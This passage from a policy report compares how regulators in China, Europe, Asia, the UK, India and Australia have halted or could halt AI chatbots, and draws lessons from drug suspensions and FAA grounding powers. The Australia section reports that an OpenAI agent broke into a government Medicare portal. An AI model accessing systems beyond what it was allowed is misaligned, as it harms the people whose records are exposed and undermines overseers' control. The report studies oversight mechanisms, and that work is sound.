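Chinese officials and scholars mostly describe the system as a balance between growth and control. 中国信息通信研究院's *互联网法治研究报告* (2025), from a research academy under MIIT, credits faster rule-making and closer joint enforcement with maintaining that balance. Zhao Peng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told 金 that the amended Cybersecurity Law should support new technology while protecting the people it affects. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said in a state television report, republished by Huanqiu (2026), that responsibility for cybersecurity used to stop at the company or the post and now extends to individuals. Personal responsibility should make managers quicker to obey an order, and perhaps quicker to withdraw a service that is only slightly risky.

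Some Chinese scholars are more critical. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the rules for human-like AI define their main terms poorly and leave it unclear which companies they regulate. It calls for risk testing in advance and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties matter for a halt because, if one company trains a model and another turns it into a companion app, officials need to know which of them to order. In *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Geopolitechs similarly doubted that companies could turn the December 2025 draft's demand for training data "consistent with socialist core values" into practical steps. Vague duties widen the grounds for a suspension, since a company that cannot tell whether it is complying is easy to accuse of a violation.

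China's general administrative law gives companies some formal protection. A company can ask for a hearing before the most severe penalties and can sue the agency afterwards, normally within six months, but the penalty usually stays in force during the case. Suing the CAC is also risky because a developer will need its cooperation for the next filing, and no large Chinese AI developer appears to have sued over a suspension. Courts hear cases against government agencies but not Party bodies, so they may not be able to review the discussion that actually decided a case.

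This arrangement is probably faster than the European one when the danger is already public. The CAC can turn to app stores and network operators as well as the developer, without having to apply an export rule beyond its intended purpose. But a mistaken order would be hard to correct, because officials need not publish their evidence and no independent body is likely to examine the order soon.

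## Checking who can act in other countries

Regulators in Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have each used laws on personal data or online content, rather than an AI law, to interrupt a well-known chatbot. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam now have general AI statutes, which give their governments very different powers. The United Kingdom, India and Australia have no such statute, so officials there would have to find a power in an older law, as Lutnick did.

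### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A hosted chatbot handles personal data almost every time someone types a prompt, so a privacy regulator's order to stop handling such data usually takes the chatbot offline.

ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which allows a temporary or permanent ban on processing. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), its president issued the order alone because it was urgent, and the board ratified it on 8 April. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists the Garante's objections: users got too little information, OpenAI had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, some answers about people were wrong,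 and nothing kept children from using ChatGPT. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company itself then blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

On 11 April, after a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, the Garante set out nine measures. It gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out seven of them and promised to suspend the order once it had. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, offer tools for objecting to that use and for correcting or deleting false information, and ask users their age before giving them access. The other two measures, an information campaign in the Italian media and a plan for proper age checks, had later deadlines. ChatGPT was back on 28 April (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023), 29 days after the order.

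OpenAI therefore knew within two weeks what it had to fix, while Anthropic learned less from Lutnick's published letters. But all seven measures concerned data and age, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon could have met all of them.

The Garante would find it harder to repeat this today. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over conduct in the same period, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in an EU country normally answers to that country's authority. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over the case. The judge noted that Article 66 still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, which last at most three months and apply only in its own country. Italy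 could therefore still switch off a chatbot in an emergency, but the Irish regulator would usually make any permanent decision.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no base in the EU when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so the Garante was free to act. On 28 January it gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to say what data they collected and whether they kept it in China. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website, and it banned the companies from processing the data of anyone in Italy.

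The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) was harsher than the order against OpenAI. It imposed a "definitive" limitation although the investigation had barely begun. It also named no measures that would end the limitation. The companies had 60 days to challenge the order in court. Christakis and Raj found the ban still in force a year later.

An order like this works only if the company obeys it. The Garante addressed it to DeepSeek alone and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the site. DeepSeek had just said that the law did not apply to it. The order also covered only DeepSeek's own service, so anyone in Italy could still download the published weights and run the model.

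South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) obtained more cooperation without issuing an order. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January and soon found faults in how the app shared data with other companies. Because these would take time to fix, the commission "recommended" a suspension and DeepSeek "accepted", according to a press release quoted by Fortune (2025). New downloads stopped on 15 February, 15 days after the commission sent its questions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025), people who already had the app or used the website could keep using them, and the commission only urged them not to enter personal information.

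In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts deleted and appoint a representative in Korea, among other steps. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that such recommendations gain the force of an official correction order if the company accepts them within ten days. An official told Asia Business Daily that DeepSeek could then decide when to resume downloads. It resumed them on 28 April, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted only some of the recommendations and that the commission had not yet been able to confirm the deletion.

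Christakis and Raj offer several reasons why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul and resisted in Rome. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models that a company had trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law put more pressure on foreign companies to have someone in the country who answers for them, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. These are plausible guesses about one company's motives. Christakis and Raj add that DeepSeek was a small firm facing a dozen regulators at once.

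Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success. In May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or comply with the GDPR, and DeepSeek did neither. In June the commissioner sent Apple and Google notices describing the app as illegal content, but the notices were not binding and both companies kept the app in their stores. DeepSeek had behaved as if Seoul would follow its recommendation with a harsher measure, but it evidently did not expect the same from Berlin.

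### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI and is also available on his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia responded using online content laws that let a government block a service nationwide.

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs suspended access to Grok on 10 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* cites Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 as the legal basis. The article makes online providers responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. A news digest from the parliament's library, Perpustakaan DPR, quotes the minister, Meutya Hafid, saying the suspension would protect women, children and the public from fake pornography.

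The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) acted a day later and left a clearer record of what led to its block. It sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which prohibits obscene online content. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the commission judged X's two replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report bad images after the fact. It blocked Grok on 11 January, eight days after the first notice. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reported that the communications minister told parliament the commission had received only 17 complaints. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026),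 a research institute in Singapore.

The MCMC said from the start that Grok would stay blocked until it had effective safeguards, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). X announced new limits on editing images of real people. After meeting officials, X confirmed that the required measures were in place, and the commission lifted the block on 23 January, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

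Indonesia waited longer and asked for a written commitment. X promised technical safeguards, restricted access to high-risk features and stricter internal policies, according to Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026). The ministry began restoring access to Grok on 1 February. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quoted an official who called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry can therefore presumably block Grok again if X breaks the commitment.

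Internet providers usually carry out a content block, so it works even if the developer ignores the order. But users can easily get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. A block also protects fewer people than it seems to, because someone in London could still have used Grok to make an image of a woman in Kuala Lumpur.

The table measures the time from the earliest dated step in each case to the block, because most of these regulators have not published the date of the first complaint.

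| Case | Agency | Legal ground | Time to block | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Garante | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 10 days from the data breach | All access from Italy | After 29 days, on seven listed measures |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Garante | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 2 days from the information request | In law, all processing of data from people in Italy; the app had already left the stores | No conditions set; ban still in force in January 2026 |
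| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | PIPC | A recommendation under the Personal Information Protection Act | 15 days from the inquiry | New app downloads | After 72 days, when DeepSeek judged that it complied |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | About two weeks after the images began to spread | Access to Grok | From the 22nd day, on a written commitment |
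| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | MCMC | Communications and Multimedia Act | 8 days from the first notice | Access to Grok | After 12 days, once X confirmed new safeguards |

### The AI statutes of South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and makes developers of very large models assess and reduce risks. This last duty starts at 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in America's FRONTIER Act.

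The Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The order must concern a breach of the Act, so the minister could not suspend a model just because it was dangerous. This may matter little for the largest models, because a developer that left a serious danger in place would probably be breaching its duty to reduce risks. But the developer of a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking might not be breaking any rule.

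The fine for disobeying the minister's order is also very low, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, can fine a company in proportion to its turnover, so a large developer still has much more to fear from it than from the ministry in charge of AI.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, gives no agency the power to halt a model and sets no penalties. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister. Under the Act, the government must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice, and those companies are expected to cooperate. When the Grok images spread in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, but the Act gave it no power to order X to do so.

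Japanese officials would also find it difficult to copy Indonesia's approach. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and many Japanese lawyers argue that internet providers violate that secrecy if they check which sites customers are visiting in order to block one. In 2018 the government urged providers to block three sites carrying pirated comics, but the resulting dispute ended without a law on blocking. The government can restrict what its own staff use, as it did in February 2025 by limiting DeepSeek in ministries over worries about personal data.

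Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, comes closest to a power to halt AI for being dangerous. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. The competent authority can also demand that they suspend, recall or reassess it. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk significant harm to life, health, property or network security, so the authority could act before any harm occurs. Systems already in use when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the authority can order a stop earlier if it finds a risk of serious damage.

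Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates enforcement, with the police and defence ministries responsible for their own fields. The law leaves the size of fines to government decrees and does not fully provide the seven parts of a halt power. For example, it sets no maximum length for a suspension. Officials could also use its broad wording to silence a chatbot for political reasons as easily as to stop a dangerous one. The law applies to AI systems rather than models, so if many Vietnamese products used one faulty foreign model, officials might have to deal with each product separately, unless the foreign developer offered its own system in Vietnam.

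### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the world's most experienced government testers of frontier models. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers and tests models with the developers' agreement. If it found that a model could help a beginner make a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and ministers but could not order anyone to switch the model off.

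Ofcom, the media regulator, can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, under the Online Safety Act 2023, but it has to go to court to block one. A judge can order internet providers and app stores to restrict access to a service that is breaking its duties, if the risk to people in Britain justifies it. The judge can also make an interim order when a breach is only likely but the danger is too great to wait for a full investigation. Requiring a court order gives companies an independent check that the MCMC's procedure lacked, but makes blocking somewhat slower.

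The Act also covers chatbots only in part, because Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, but said it could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app. In February the government announced it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would help against abusive images and some instructions for crimes, but would do little about an agent that broke into computers without showing anybody illegal content.

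Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, can also order a company to stop processing data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. In October 2023 the commissioner threatened to stop Snap's chatbot, My AI, over its risks to children's privacy. Snap produced a better risk assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an order.

Ministers would need a different power to deal with a danger to national security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, lets the technology secretary give binding directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. It also regulates large data centres, so a minister might direct a British data centre to stop running a model. The power would be much less useful against a developer that served British users using computers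 abroad.

The other possibility is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. When an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, ministers can make temporary law by regulation, including bans on specified activities. They must be satisfied that existing law is inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. These powers look wide enough to order a company in Britain to suspend a model. But no government has used them, even during the Covid pandemic, and officials drafting such an order would have no precedent to follow and no standard of evidence for AI.

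### India

India's government can block online content quickly and in secret. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 applies to any information that a computer generates, transmits, receives, stores or hosts. That wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot's answers and probably a file of model weights on a download site. The government must rely on one of the listed grounds, which include the security of the state, public order and the country's defence. A jailbreak that exposed hospital networks to attack would fit these grounds more easily than a chatbot that gave bad medical advice.

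In India, a committee normally considers a proposed block and tries to hear the company. In an emergency, the IT ministry's top official can order an interim block without a hearing, but the case must go to the committee within 48 hours. The rules require confidentiality, so outsiders rarely see the reasons for a block. Staff of an online intermediary who disobey an order can go to prison for up to seven years. India used this power in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash with China.

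Two other bodies have relevant powers. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, receives reports of cyber incidents within six hours and can give binding instructions on how to respond. It would probably be the first to understand a hacking danger. The Department of Telecommunications licenses internet providers and passes blocking orders on to them. The home secretary of the central government or of a state can order an internet shutdown in an area during a public emergency, but this would cut off far more than an AI model.

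On 2 January 2026, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the Grok images, and warned that the company could lose its legal protection for what users post. X removed about 3,500 posts and deleted some 600 accounts, while the ministry did not block Grok. Earlier, in March 2024, the ministry had advised companies to get its permission before launching unreliable or under-tested AI models in India, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after an outcry from start-ups.

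### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A halt power would not have helped during those three months, because nobody who might have used it knew about the breach.

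Once it knew, the government had several laws it could use, none written for this. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can authorise binding directions to the operator of a critical asset after a serious cyber incident, if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with it. This power applies to the victim of an attack, such as a hospital or data centre in Australia, but would rarely apply to a developer running the agent from another country. The privacy commissioner can ask a court for an injunction and large penalties. The eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of the worst illegal content, but the online safety law does not cover stolen health records.

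Australian consumer law might let a minister halt some AI products. A minister can ban a type of consumer good for 60 days, and extend the ban to 120, if the good may injure someone. The minister can also order a recall. The law covers foreseeable misuse, which could include jailbreaking, as well as normal use, and its definition of goods expressly includes computer software. America's consumer safety statute refers to an "article", which makes it much harder to apply to software. A developer would argue that a hosted chatbot is a service and that a model sold to businesses is not a consumer good. Those objections are strong for a frontier model reached through an API and weaker for an AI toy or a downloaded app. No minister appears to have tried to use these powers on an AI product.

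The Department of Home Affairs can also tell other government bodies what to remove from their systems. In February 2025 it made them remove DeepSeek and block access to it, though the public could still use DeepSeek. Several large telecom companies then imposed similar bans on their staff.

### Testing the pattern on Grok

These cases suggest that the agency that acts is often the one with an order it can use, regardless of how much it knows about the danger. The DeepSeek and ChatGPT cases are poor tests of this idea because, when the Garante and the PIPC acted, neither country had a specialised AI regulator with its own halt power. Italy's cybersecurity agency, for instance, received its role under the AI Act only in September 2025.

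Grok is a better test because many governments faced the same danger in the same month, and all of them could see the images. Indonesia and Malaysia had the power to order a block directly and did so by 11 January. In Britain, Ofcom would have needed a judge's approval for a block, and it opened an investigation. Japan had no power to issue an order and made a request instead. Knowledge of the model does not explain these differences, since Britain had by far the strongest testing institute of the four countries.

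India fits this pattern less well. It had one of the fastest blocking powers anywhere but chose to send a letter instead. The legal grounds for using that power are a poor match for sexual images, and X gave way quickly, so officials may have seen no need for more. Indonesia and Malaysia also have unusually strict laws against pornography, which made a block easier to justify there. A usable order may be necessary for a fast halt, but a government must still be willing to use it. South Korea's success with DeepSeek shows that a government can get results without issuing the order if the company expects it to.

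The Garante and the MCMC each acted on a kind of harm it understood, the Garante on data protection and the MCMC on obscene images. Both would have more trouble with a danger that their laws don't describe, such as that posed by Tarn's Heron 2, the invented model whose jailbreak produces attacks on hospital networks. The Garante could stop Heron 2 only by finding a fault in how Tarn handled personal data, and would have to lift the halt once Tarn corrected that fault, even if the jailbreak still worked. In Malaysia, the MCMC would have to argue that attack code is unlawful content.

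India could block Heron 2 on state security grounds within a day or so, and Vietnam could demand a suspension because hospitals were at risk. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could probably reproduce the jailbreak faster than any of these agencies. Ministers would then have to persuade Tarn to withdraw the model, or try using the Civil Contingencies Act for the first time.

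## How regulators stop a medicine already on sale

Medicines regulators can stop a product because it is dangerous, which most of the agencies described so far cannot do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market, but once the drug is on sale, the agency usually has to persuade the manufacturer to remove it.

### From approval to suspension in the United States

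The FDA approves a new drug for sale only after the company shows in trials on patients that it is safe and effective for a stated use, such as controlling blood sugar in adults with diabetes. Trials rarely include more than a few thousand people, so uncommon side effects often appear only after approval. Manufacturers therefore have to keep reporting side effects to the FDA, and must report any that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days. Under the drug statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), a manufacturer that repeatedly or deliberately fails to report can lose its approval.

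In February 2026, a federal judge hearing Louisiana's lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone asked what the FDA could do immediately if it learned of a danger while reviewing a drug. According to the FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), the only formal order that takes effect at once is a suspension, which the FDA itself cannot issue. The agency's other measures take longer, especially if the company resists.

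| Measure | Who decides | Time if the company resists |
|---|---|---|
| New warning on the label | FDA | About 90 days before the company must file the new text, longer if it appeals |
| New limits on prescribing or dispensing | FDA | Typically up to 120 days for the company to propose them and 180 for the FDA to decide |
| Request to stop selling | FDA | No deadline, and the company may refuse |
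| Withdrawal of approval | FDA, after offering a hearing | Months or years |
| Suspension of approval | The health secretary alone | Immediate, with a hearing afterwards |

To withdraw a drug's approval, the FDA must notify the manufacturer of its reasons and offer a hearing, under the rules in eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The drug can stay on sale in the meantime. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* describes how the manufacturer of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, fought the FDA for two and a half years, more than four times as long as the agency had taken to approve it. The FDA objected that Makena did not work, so the case is weaker evidence of how the agency would treat a drug that was killing people.

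The health secretary can avoid this delay under 21 U.S.C. 355(e) by suspending an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, though an acting secretary can make it in the secretary's absence. According to the eCFR, suspending a brand-name drug's approval on this ground also suspends the approvals of generic copies that relied on it.

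### The phenformin suspension of 1977

Phenformin was a pill for adults with diabetes. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing the drug from the market. The manufacturers changed the label the following January and argued that this would reduce cases.

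On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend phenformin. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano ordered the suspension on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

In *Memorandum and Order*, Corcoran, the judge who reviewed the order, set out Califano's evidence. Norway and Canada had already ended sales, and diabetes clinics in several large American hospitals had stopped using the drug. The FDA's drug bureau estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. The ordinary procedure would take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. The ranges for deaths were very wide, and Califano acknowledged that experts disagreed about how common lactic acidosis was.

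Secretary Califano considered how likely and how severe the harm would be during the ordinary procedure. He also asked what would happen to patients who suddenly lost the drug, whether the FDA would probably withdraw it anyway, and whether a milder measure would protect the public.

Califano's order let sales continue for 90 days, until 23 October, so that patients could change treatment. He also let a small number who needed phenformin stay on it. By the bureau's figures, between 12 and 180 people could have died during those 90 days if use had not fallen. Califano accepted some of that risk because stopping the drug abruptly could also harm patients.

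Seven doctors and six patients sued in August, arguing that the hazard was not "imminent" because much of the data had long been available. Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure ends, even if there is no sudden crisis. He considered only whether Califano had a rational basis for acting, not which experts were right about phenformin.

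Corcoran noted that no secretary had used the power before, and none appears to have used it against a drug since. In the 1980s, Health Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to use it against the arthritis drug phenylbutazone and a related medicine. According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, the FDA's best estimate was 16 deaths per million users, and Heckler compared this with the much higher rate for phenformin. The 1977 phenformin order had given later secretaries a benchmark that is not in the statute.

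### A vaccine suspended in 2025

The closest recent case involved Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Vaccines come under a different statute, which does not reserve suspension for the secretary. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) follows the case through the FDA's timeline, which starts on 15 April 2025. The FDA was receiving reports that vaccinated people, including fairly healthy people under 65, had developed a chikungunya-like illness. It first approved a new safety warning. On 21 August the manufacturer gave no sign that it would stop distribution voluntarily, and the FDA suspended the licence the next day, 129 days after the timeline starts.

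Vinayak Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, made the decision. The case shows how quickly a specialist with the power to suspend can act after a company declines to cooperate. But it doesn't prove that drug suspensions are so rare because only the secretary can order them, since Morgan Lewis describes the FDA's use of its suspension powers in general as rare. The decision was also open to dispute, as European regulators had reviewed the vaccine that summer and kept it on sale.

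### Why the FDA has to ask for most drug recalls

A suspension makes further sales illegal, but it takes a recall to bring back the packets already in pharmacies and homes. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, food, and biological products such as vaccines and blood. It can also recall controlled substances, such as opioids, if there is a reasonable probability that the drug would cause serious harm or death. According to PolicyRisk's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, the FDA first orders the company to stop distribution, and the company can have an informal hearing within ten days.

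For most other drugs, the FDA can only ask the company for a recall, not order one. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Public Citizen, the parent organisation of the group that petitioned against phenformin, said most people "would be shocked" to learn this. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a March bill in the U.S. Congress, would extend the FDA's power to order recalls of controlled substances to all drugs.

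Companies usually agree to recalls, and sometimes act before anyone asks. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* cites the withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller Merck began selling in 1999, as an example of one that followed safety monitoring. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The label gained a warning in 2002. In September 2004 a second trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx as among those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, without an order from the FDA.

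Merck had good reasons to withdraw Vioxx. Further sales would have exposed it to more lawsuits, and it later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the American ones. The FDA could also have warned doctors publicly or gone to court, and Merck needed the agency's approval for future drugs. But Merck didn't withdraw Vioxx until more than four years after the first worrying trial. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that the drug may have caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

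The FDA's record with food suggests that the power to order a recall works mainly as a threat. Congress gave the agency that power in 2011, and by late 2018 the FDA had used it only once, against a company whose powdered kratom, a herbal product, contained Salmonella. In two other cases, companies recalled their food after the FDA had begun the process of ordering a recall. Requests can also work without that threat, so an order is most useful against the occasional company that refuses. In April 2020 the FDA asked every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine, sold as Zantac, to withdraw it, and the drug soon disappeared from American pharmacies.

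### How the European Union handles an urgent case

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) lets a member state suspend a medicine on its own territory when public health requires urgent action. The state must give its reasons to the other members, the Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day. The Union then reviews the suspension, which can last until the Union reaches a final decision. During the review, the Commission can also ask other member states to take temporary measures.

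A review also starts if a company tells regulators that it has stopped selling a medicine over safety concerns. A manufacturer therefore cannot stop selling the medicine in one country and continue in others without regulators examining why. The Agency also checks whether the same danger affects similar medicines.

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* sets out the timetable for a safety review. The Agency's safety committee publishes the concern and its questions, and companies, doctors and patients have up to 20 days to send evidence. The committee then has up to 60 days to make a recommendation, or less in an emergency. A second body has up to 30 days to adopt a position. Because these bodies meet monthly, the review can take four months or more. The European Commission then makes the result binding. But if the medicine has only national approvals and the national authorities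 all agree, they carry out the result themselves.

An EU review can reverse a member country's decision to suspend a drug. In January 2013 France announced that it would suspend Diane 35, an acne drug that many women used as a contraceptive, after linking it to four deaths (Citeline's *France Suspends Bayer Diane 35*). In May the EU review concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for a narrower group of patients, and it returned to French pharmacies the following year.

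When a danger appears less urgent, the EU uses a slower procedure. On 28 August 2025, Romania requested a review of levamisole, a treatment for parasitic worms, over concern that it could cause a rare form of brain damage. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended withdrawal, and the national authorities' joint body endorsed the recommendation on 26 March 2026, 210 days after Romania's request (European Medicines Agency, *Levamisole-containing medicinal products*, 2026).

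Article 79 of the AI Act similarly lets one country act first, and the rest of the Union then follows or objects. But the article doesn't send each case to a scientific committee, so a country that banned a chatbot might have to convince the Commission without the shared expert review that medicines get.

### What a government could copy for AI

A government could adopt the FDA's rules for stopping products without requiring approval of models before release, as some proposals for an "FDA for AI" would. One useful part of those rules is a threshold written in advance. Congress added the "imminent hazard" test in 1962, so in 1977 Califano had a standard to apply, and Corcoran could check Califano's decision against it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on a test about foreign military intelligence, which had little to do with the worry about a jailbreak.

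Califano's questions would also work for a dangerous model. An official could ask how much damage the model might do in the weeks a full investigation would take, and whether a milder measure would be enough. To answer the second question in the Fable 5 case, officials would have had to consider leaving the model online while Anthropic built its new classifier.

The phenformin case also shows a gap in the FRONTIER Act's trigger, which requires a risk of large-scale harm from a single incident. Phenformin would never have met that test, however many patients it killed, because it killed them one at a time. A chatbot that gave lethal medical advice might not meet it either.

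The drug statute specifies who decides and who stands in when that person is away. Reserving the decision for a cabinet member makes a prominent person accountable for it, but that person may hesitate or act for political reasons. Continuous safety reporting would also carry over to AI. Drug companies report individual side effects, which lets regulators notice a pattern before a disaster, whereas California's SB 53 requires reports only of critical incidents.

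The statistics used to justify suspending a drug are harder to produce for an AI model. The FDA could estimate phenformin's death toll because doctors had counted cases among known numbers of patients. A jailbreak that helps hackers may cause no harm for months and then let them shut down several hospitals in a day, depending on who finds it. Tests can measure how often a model completes an attack, but not how often people will attempt one.

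The FDA also approves a drug for stated uses, so it can compare benefits and risks for a particular group of patients. A frontier model isn't limited to stated uses. Heron 2, Tarn's invented model, might schedule deliveries for one customer and write attacks on hospitals for another. Phenformin's users got its benefits as well as its risks, but the hospitals would bear only the risk.

Halting a hosted model is easier than recalling a drug, because the developer can turn it off without collecting anything from its users. Published weights are harder to halt than pills, because copies don't run out or expire. Halting a drug in one country did not protect people elsewhere. Twenty years after Califano's order, Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali (1997), in *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem*, warned that phenformin was still harming patients in Italy.

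## How aviation authorities ground an aircraft type

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can ground an aircraft type on the same day it decides to, whereas suspending the drug phenformin took months. The FAA approves each new design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft of that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. If the design later proves unsafe, the agency can act in several ways.

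### The FAA's tools and their deadlines

The usual tool is an airworthiness directive, a rule that requires owners to inspect, repair or change their aircraft, or to keep them on the ground until they have. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes a standard procedure in which the agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before adopting the rule. If the work can't wait 60 days, the FAA adopts the rule first and takes comments afterwards. An emergency directive is faster still, because the agency sends it directly to all known owners and operators, and it binds whoever receives it.

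The FAA's broadest power is the emergency order under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c). According to the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the administrator need only be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety to issue an order immediately and without notice, but must then immediately begin a formal proceeding about the emergency. The power also covers emergencies other than faulty aircraft. In November 2025 the FAA (2025) used it to make airlines cut flights at busy airports that were short of air traffic controllers.

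The FAA can also suspend a certificate, including the type certificate for a whole design. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the suspension on hold, unless the FAA declares an emergency. The holder can ask the board to decide quickly whether the emergency exists. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), the board isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact.

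| Tool | When it takes effect | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airworthiness directive | After public comment | None fixed; usually takes months |
| Emergency directive | When the owner or operator receives it | The FAA normally publishes it within 30 days, so that it binds everyone |
| Emergency order | Immediately | 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review |
| Emergency suspension of a certificate | Immediately | 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and 5 days for the NTSB to rule on that; 10 days to appeal the suspension itself, and 60 days for the NTSB to decide |

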